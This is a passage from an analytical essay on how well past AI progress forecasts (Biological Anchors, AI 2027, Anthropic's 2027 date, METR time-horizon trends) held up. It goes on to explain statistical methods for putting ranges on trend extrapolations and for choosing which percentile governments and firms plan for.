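Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition. In 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Extending that trend would have given progress of about 68% a year. Cotra lowered the estimate because she expected slower progress on a harder and less well-defined goal. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment halved the growth rate, but the measured rate was about twice the unadjusted trend. According to the review, later research found that algorithms improve much faster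 on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet. Cotra said she had spent the least time on this part of her model.

*Takeoff speeds update*, a report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model, puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in that version. A compute requirement that would take 30 years to reach at 2.5-fold growth would take 11 years at 12-fold. Putting the measured growth into Davidson's model moves its estimated date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

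That is a revised forecast, not an outcome. Nobody can check the 2050s date until AGI arrives, and faster growth in effective compute doesn't show that Cotra was right about how much AGI needs. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the review, objects that this requirement is the hard part to estimate. The record shows only that one input grew far faster than Cotra, a careful forecaster, expected, after she had deliberately adjusted its trend downwards.

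### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that AI would automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, because each generation of AI would speed up research on the next. AI Futures Project's self-assessment, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), scored the predictions for 2025 and found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 with an allowance for slower growth in compute and staff.

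The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen concern compute, so the authors first averaged within each category, which gives 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors chose their method because they care more about what AI can do than about how much compute it uses, but it would also be fair to report a smaller shortfall.

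Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion around October, rather than in June as predicted.

On the 80% time horizon, AI progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model behind the graph. The critics who said the published curve was too steep were right, but the model was also roughly right.

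That model predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's November figure of about 40 hours at 50% success suggests 5 to 10 hours at 80%, and Naam's estimate of nine hours falls in that range. AI was on pace with the model's accelerating forecast in early 2026 but more than tenfold behind it by November, even though horizons had kept growing quickly.

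AI's effect on research may now be ahead of the scenario, though AI Futures Project found it behind pace in early 2026. The scenario had AI speeding up algorithmic progress 1.9-fold by the end of that year. METR's November estimate for Anthropic is already higher, at 2.5 to 3.5 times the old pace, mostly because of AI. If that estimate is right and holds beyond one company, the scenario underestimated how much AI helps researchers, even though it expected AI's ability to work alone to improve faster than it did.

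### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. It also made weaker statements, writing in the formal submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, tried to make Anthropic's forecast testable. Its author assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%. He proposed counting the forecast as clearly failed if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, most remote scientific research within a company, or most remote office work. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

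March 2027 has not arrived, but the post also lists earlier milestones. For powerful AI to exist by then, AI would have to succeed at most two-week engineering tasks by June 2026 and at most tasks lasting many months by September. In October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. That is far behind the timeline, even allowing for differences between companies. In Redwood Research's view, Amodei's earlier forecast that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025 was also wrong.

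Yet the trend that the post's author preferred was too low. He extended METR's line to the end of 2026 and got 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. METR judged that the best internal models had probably reached both levels in early 2026, and the best public models were at about 40 hours by November. He was, if anything, too optimistic about work inside AI companies, where he expected agents to complete nearly day-long tasks more often than not by December.

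If powerful AI has not appeared by July 2027, that will favour his 6% forecast over Anthropic's 50% by less than two to one, because Anthropic's forecast left a 50% chance of that outcome. If it has appeared, that will favour Anthropic's forecast by about eight to one. For now, the earlier milestones are more informative, and they count against Anthropic's date.

### How many separate tests these are

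Seven of these cases compare an outcome with a simple extension of past growth:

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute in *Biological Anchors* | 2020 | Above |
| Straight line through leading models' capabilities | September 2024 (reconstructed later) | Slightly above |
| Two-step method, SWE-bench Verified | February 2025 | Below |
| Two-step method, Cybench | February 2025 | Above |
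| Two-step method, RE-Bench | February 2025 | Above |
| METR's seven-month line | March 2025 | Above |
| METR's line extended to the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | Above |

Six or more of the seven outcomes would land above the extrapolations about 6% of the time if the extrapolations were independent medians, and about six times in a million if they were independent 90% upper bounds. Taken at face value, the table rules out treating the extrapolations as upper bounds and suggests that they were too low even as central forecasts.

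But the cases are not independent. In METR's data, o3, GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are all above the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the forecaster restarts the line from each new model, it predicts 177 minutes for GPT-5 and 308 for Opus 4.5, close to the measured 214 and 320. Only o3 and Opus 4.6 are still far above the line, at about 1.7 times the prediction. Those two jumps account for most of what looked like four misses, and the Opus 4.6 measurement is the noisiest in the set.

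Reasoning models and heavy spending also raised the scores in most of the other rows. Six of the seven forecasts were made between September 2024 and late 2025, during one boom. If the whole table counts as a single episode in which AI beat the trend, the evidence favours treating the trend line as a median rather than a 90% upper bound by five to one. If *Biological Anchors* counts as a separate episode, the ratio is 25 to one. Either ratio is a good reason to doubt that straight trend lines have been upper bounds, but neither shows that medians on the trend line are too low, because two independent outcomes would both beat a correct median a quarter of the time. The forecast of a plateau by Ge and colleagues, which new models exceeded within months, belongs to the same episode and adds little evidence.

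### Which trends and tests get into the record

If researchers track many abilities that all improve at the same underlying rate, noise will make some appear to improve faster. The steepest chart gets the most attention, and later growth will tend to be slower than it implies. Redwood Research warns that this selection effect could be significant for METR's trend. It can't explain the misses in the cases above, because AI progressed faster than the famous trends predicted. It is a bigger concern for the newest and steepest trends, such as METR's 89-day doubling time since 2024.

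Which abilities have a forecasting record also depends on attention. Software, mathematics and hacking have good benchmarks because developers work on them and computers can check the answers. Where AI has improved slowly, there is often no well-known trend to extend, and so no failed forecast to count. The record therefore covers the abilities that improved fastest. AI's wider abilities may have fallen short of expectations that nobody recorded as numbers.

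A nearly saturated test can hide progress that was faster than forecast. SWE-bench Verified is the only row in the table where AI ended up below the forecast. Separate analyses suggest that 5% to 10% of its problems are faulty, so the highest achievable score is probably 90% to 95%, only slightly above the forecasts of 87% and 88%. Together, all the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems. The score could easily have been 20 points below these forecasts, but not 20 points above them. The ceiling does not fully explain the actual score of 80.9%, though, which Epoch finds slightly puzzling.

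The same problem affects time horizons. If a model had jumped to a time horizon of 100 hours in the spring of 2026, far beyond what METR could measure reliably, METR could have reported little more than that the horizon was long. Such a record would show that a model was above the trend, but a very large overshoot would look much like a small one.

Nearly all of these forecasts looked a year ahead or less. The trend lines that people call upper bounds often run to 2030 or beyond, past the point where money and chips may run short. A trend line that underestimates progress in its first year can still overestimate it by the fifth. *Biological Anchors* is the only case here that spans several years, and the shortage that might have slowed progress did not occur in that time.

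## Turning a trend into a forecast with a stated range

The record for AI is short, but records for other technologies cover decades. A forecaster can use these longer records to put a tested range around a trend line and to see how often slowdowns arrived when people expected them.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the costs of products such as transistors, solar panels and plastics. These costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each year, with some noise. They describe this as a random walk with drift:

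y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. In an ordinary regression, such as the one behind METR's line, a shock affects one data point, and the next point should be near the line again. In a random walk, a shock shifts all later values too, so a forecaster starts from the latest value, not from the fitted line, and adds μ for each year ahead. Restarting METR's line from each new model is a forecast of this kind, and it predicted GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fairly well.

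If a forecaster looks τ years ahead and has observed m yearly changes, her average squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up over the years. The second comes from error in her estimate of μ, because a small mistake in the yearly rate is repeated every year. The table gives the square root of this expression for K = 1, so an entry of 2 means a typical error twice as large as one year's typical shock.

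| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 6 years of data | 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

METR's record since 2024 is roughly two years long, and its whole record in 2025 was six years long. Using the shorter record adds little to the typical error of a one-year forecast, but it makes the typical error of an eight-year forecast almost 50% larger.

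Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies. For each one, they repeatedly picked a past year, estimated the rate from the six most recent years of prices at that point, and forecast up to 20 years ahead, producing 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tended to be followed by another. Longer records gave smaller errors, which favours starting METR's line in 2019 unless the pace changed in 2024.

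They found no significant tendency for forecasts up to 11 years ahead to be too high or too low. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, though fewer technologies had long enough records to test this. So for these technologies, the extended trend was a good median forecast for about a decade, even though some of the trends broke in that time.

The test probably makes extrapolating trends look a little more accurate than it is. The researchers began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the full period, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

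Applying the method to AI requires a value for K. Among the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so technologies that improved faster were less predictable. METR's original line rises by 1.22 a year in natural logarithms, which would make K about 0.95. This estimate goes beyond the data behind the relationship, since the fastest-improving technology in the sample, DNA sequencing, improved by only 0.84 a year, and the sample tracked costs rather than time horizons.

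With that K, METR's first year looks less remarkable. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 3.8 times the value on the line from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an overshoot at least that large would have about a 10% chance. The range becomes very wide over four years. The line puts the horizon at 167 hours in mid-2029, and the formula gives an 80% range from 7 to 3,800 hours. Kwa and colleagues' interval for the date leaves out any change of pace and corresponds to roughly 50 to 570 hours. The wider range is closer to what a forecaster needs, but even it may be too narrow, because squared errors in the test were twice what the formula predicts.

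On this method the line is the median, and the 90% upper bound for mid-2029 is 23 times higher.

Forecasts can also extrapolate from a variable other than time. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Similarly, one can plot AI capabilities against compute instead of release dates. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts based on Wright's law with forecasts based on time trends and finds that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size. The two are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially, but they diverge once that growth slows. A trend in AI compute would likewise diverge from a trend over time once compute growth slowed.

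### Damped trends

Forecasters in business often flatten a trend gradually instead of extending it at full strength. In the method that Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested, the forecast for h periods ahead is

S + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × T

S is the current level, T is the current change per period, and φ is the damping factor. The trend continues as a straight line if φ = 1, stops at once if φ = 0, and levels off towards a ceiling for values in between. The table shows how many doublings are still to come for a time horizon that now doubles three times a year.

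| Years ahead | No damping (φ = 1) | Mild damping (φ = 0.9) | Strong damping (φ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 9.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 30 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Ceiling | None | 27 | 7 |

Mild damping hardly changes a one-year forecast but removes more than 12 doublings from a ten-year one.

Gardner and McKenzie used 1,001 series, mostly company and industry sales and economic statistics, and estimated φ from the past data in each series. The average error across all forecast lengths was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% without. Damping made little difference one or two periods ahead but helped more at longer ranges, because straight lines tended to overshoot. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) report that in a later competition with 3,003 series, the fitted trend was damped in 70% or 84% of cases, depending on how the calculation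 started.

This is evidence that extended trends are usually too high, at least for sales and economic statistics, but it is weaker evidence for AI. The 1985 study also included results for a subset of 111 series. Most of the yearly series had strong trends. The method damped only about a fifth of the yearly series and was no more accurate on them than straight lines. The gains came from quarterly and monthly series with erratic trends. A rival system that damped every series produced forecasts well below the data wherever the trend was strong, and some of its errors were extremely large. METR's time horizons resemble the strong yearly trends much more than the erratic monthly ones.

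The damping factor φ can also be read as the probability that a trend continues unchanged through each period rather than stopping for good, as in one of the models that Gardner and McKenzie describe. The damped forecast is then the average over all possible stopping dates. With φ = 0.9, the trend has a 66% chance of lasting four years, so the median is still the full 12 doublings although the average is 9.3. The median falls below the undamped trend only in the seventh year. Damping a trend this way also assumes that it can stop but never speed up, and for AI that assumption needs its own justification.

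### Slowdowns that forecasters expected too soon

Forecasts can be far too low when forecasters damp a strong trend without evidence from the trend itself, as happened with solar power. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly outlook with several scenarios. The world installed 50 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2015, but the outlooks of 2002 to 2010 had projected 1 to 5, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article from Greenpeace's news outlet, Unearthed.

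In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra that shows the IEA repeating the same error. Each year the agency raises its starting point to match the latest installations, then holds annual installations flat for decades, which amounts to setting φ to zero in the damping formula. Koomey points out that this is internally inconsistent. If the world installed 100 gigawatts a year for two decades, total production would keep doubling, each doubling would cut costs by 20% to 25%, and cheaper panels should sell better. He suspects that the model contained arbitrary limits on solar power's share of a grid.

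The IEA replied that its scenarios were not forecasts, as statistical agencies had said of their population projections. But the IEA also publishes five-year outlooks for renewables that it does call forecasts. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found in 2016 that these had shown growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, while actual growth had risen every year for a decade. By 2022 the agency had raised its forecast for renewables growth by 76% in two years, as Gabbatiss (2022) reports in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*.

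Academic models did no better on costs. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year. Many such models assume a minimum cost, and solar costs have repeatedly fallen below those minimums. A 2010 forecast that simply extended Wright's law came much closer.

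Experts don't always err on the cautious side, though. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. In pv magazine, researchers at LUT University report that the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 underestimated solar growth but were largely accurate on total energy demand, which changes more slowly. Solar power is also famous partly because forecasters got it so wrong, so we can't infer from it how often they make such errors.

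The solar forecasters had no reason to expect the slowdown to begin in the year after each outlook. A forecaster who predicts that an AI trend will slow has a stronger case if she can name the limit and roughly when it will start to slow progress, as one can for the supply of chips around 2030.

### How long a trend lasts

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential eventually flattens and argues that the best way to predict when is to understand the underlying process, as one can with an epidemic. When nobody understands the process, it proposes using Lindy's law and expecting the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

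The reasoning is that an observer probably isn't seeing a trend right at its start or its end. If she is equally likely to be at any point in its life, a trend that has lasted T years will last at least t more with probability

T / (T + t)

Setting t equal to T gives a probability of one half. If AI's current trend began in 2019 and is seven years old, the median time remaining is seven years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The 80% range for the time remaining runs from about nine months to 63 years. The seven-year figure is a median, although the article says that a process will continue this long "on average". The average is infinite, because the formula gives very long durations too much probability for the average to be finite.

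The answer also depends on which start date the forecaster chooses for the trend. Counted from 2019, the trend has a 64% chance of lasting until 2030, but the chance drops to 33% if the count starts two years ago, in 2024, when reasoning models appeared and the pace picked up. The observer is also not looking at a random point in the trend's life. People started writing about METR's chart because it had become steep, and a trend may attract the most attention shortly before it breaks. Finally, the rule leaves out anything else a forecaster knows, such as which data centres are already under construction.

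Lindy's law also doesn't predict the direction in which a trend will break, but it does limit how high a percentile the trend line can represent in a forecast. If the trend has a 64% chance of continuing unchanged until 2030 and every break is a slowdown, the outcome falls below the line in all of the 36% of cases where the trend breaks and in half of the 64% where it doesn't, a total probability of 68%. With the 2024 start, the probability is 83%. For the line to be a 90% upper bound for 2030 by this reasoning, the trend would have to be no more than a year old and able to break only downward.

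### Combining slower, unchanged and faster progress

A forecaster who knows something about the causes can give each possibility a weight. Suppose one forecaster gives 40% to slower progress, 40% to an unchanged trend and 20% to faster progress. If half of the unchanged cases fall below the trend line, the line is at the 60th percentile of her forecast. A more sceptical forecaster gives 70%, 25% and 5%, which puts the line at the 82.5th percentile.

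To get a range, both must also put numbers on "slower" and "faster". Suppose they agree that slower means 1 to 2.5 doublings of the time horizon a year, unchanged means 2.5 to 3.5, and faster means 3.5 to 6, with every rate inside a band equally likely. They start from METR's figure of about 40 hours in November 2026 and look two years ahead.

| | First forecaster (40/40/20) | Sceptic (70/25/5) |
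|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 270 hours | 220 hours |
| Median | 1,800 hours | 710 hours |
| Trend line (3 doublings a year) | 2,560 hours | 2,560 hours |
| 90th percentile | 29,000 hours | 3,900 hours |

Even the sceptic's 90% upper bound in the table is 50% above the trend line. The weights are only illustrations, but that bound would still be above the trend line with many other choices of weights.

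The two forecasters disagree more about levels than about dates. If each rate holds until AI reaches tasks that take a working year, the first forecaster's median date is around December 2028 and the sceptic's is August 2029. But the first forecaster's upper bound is more than seven times the sceptic's, and it depends heavily on the guess that faster progress could mean up to six doublings a year. Where the trend line falls in the forecast depends only on the weights.

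A forecaster should give slower progress more weight for later target years, when chips or money may run short, but should avoid counting the same risk twice. The range from Farmer and Lafond already includes the ordinary trend breaks in 53 technologies, so a forecaster who starts from it should add a slowdown only for a cause that those technologies did not face, such as AI spending reaching a large share of world output.

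### When the average differs from the median

People often summarise uncertainty with an average instead of a median, and the two can differ widely for a fast-growing quantity. Suppose a time horizon will double once, twice or three times a year for the next two years, and the three rates are equally likely. The horizon then grows 4-fold, 16-fold or 64-fold. The median is 16-fold, which matches the trend line of two doublings a year. The average is 28-fold, because the fast case is much further above the median than the slow case is below it.

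When a success rate is near its ceiling, the average is below the median instead of above it. The projected success rate on 1.5-hour tasks in 2030 is 93% if the log-odds keep growing at the past rate, 84% if they grow half as fast, and 97% if they grow one and a half times as fast. If these three cases are again equally likely, the median is 93% and the average is 91%, because faster growth adds only 4 points near the ceiling, while slower growth removes 9.

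So a forecaster with one set of beliefs can report an average that is above the trend when measured in hours and below it when measured in success rates. The median stays on the trend line in both, which is a good reason to state medians, as Farmer and Lafond do. They add that in their model the expected cost becomes infinitely large as the forecast gets longer, because the rate is uncertain, but the median does not. The average is still the right figure for someone whose gains or losses are proportional to the quantity, such as an investor with shares in many AI companies.

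### Moving an upper bound towards the middle

A forecaster can turn an upper bound into a central estimate by stating how much too high she thinks it is. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 model of when AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model first estimates how much compute would be enough to train a system whose scientific writing an expert judge could not tell from a human's. It then extends trends in spending, chips and algorithms to find when developers could afford that much.

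Epoch AI calls its estimate of the compute needed a soft upper bound. Training a system to fully imitate human experts would probably be sufficient, but someone may find a way to automate good reasoning with less compute. At first the model used this bound directly. In July 2023, Epoch began shrinking each estimate's distance from 10²⁵ operations, about the size of the largest training run at the time, to five sevenths of its original value on a logarithmic scale. An estimate of 10³² becomes 10³⁰, which brings the date forward by about 20 months if effective compute grows 15.6-fold a year.

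The adjusted model gave a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch said these were the results of an extrapolation, not its overall view. The five sevenths is open to dispute because it depends on how likely a cheaper method is, but anyone who disagrees can change it and see how the date changes. Mertens and colleagues attach no such number to their "upper bound".

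### Which part of the range to plan for

Official bodies often publish scenarios without probabilities, which is safe only if readers don't mistake the spread of the scenarios for the range of likely outcomes. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares scenarios from the database of the UN's climate panel with statistical forecasts based on the same future growth in solar and wind power. The wind scenarios fit the forecasts well, but 85% of the solar scenarios have costs above the median forecast. For both technologies, the statistical forecasts show much more uncertainty than the whole set of scenarios. Scenarios from many models can be close together because the models share an assumption, even if that assumption is false.

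In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to build scenarios rather than argue over exact probabilities. Defence planners similarly prepare for attacks they think unlikely, because the damage would be so great. This approach works for deciding which contingencies deserve a plan, but deciding how much to spend on each requires at least a rough probability and a comparison of the consequences of spending too much and too little.

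Suppose a government can prepare for AI in steps, each covering a somewhat more capable system. An unnecessary step wastes one unit of money, and skipping a necessary one does nine units of damage. Another step is then worth taking if the chance of needing it is above 10%, so the government should prepare up to the 90th percentile of its capability forecast. If both mistakes were equally harmful, it should prepare for the median.

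Preparing for dangerous capabilities resembles the first case. Safeguards introduced a year early cost some money and cause some inconvenience, but if they come a year late they may not help at all. In the mixtures above, the 90th percentile lies above the trend line for both forecasters, so even the sceptic should prepare for more capable AI than the trend implies, and treating the line as an upper bound is the most harmful way for a safety planner to misread it.

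Labour policy is closer to the second case. A retraining programme can start too early and steer people away from jobs that still exist, or start too late and leave them without work, so the median is a sensible target. The median should be for adoption rather than capability, since adoption usually comes later. Sarma and colleagues suggest that workforce measures should respond to observable effects, such as job losses and changes in productivity, while safety measures should respond to what AI systems can do. Waiting for observed effects is reasonable for benefits that a government can raise within months, but less so for a four-year degree course.

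A firm that wants to close a department because it expects AI to do the work soon would be hurt more by overestimating AI progress than by underestimating it. It should plan for something like the 10th percentile, which is about a tenth of the trend value or less in both mixtures.

Sarma and colleagues also want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. One of their examples is an AI system that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If METR's figure of 40 hours in November 2026 doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two working weeks in about March 2027, though only at a 50% success rate and on tasks that a computer can score. A government that adopts this trigger has to decide beforehand whether a 50% success rate is enough.
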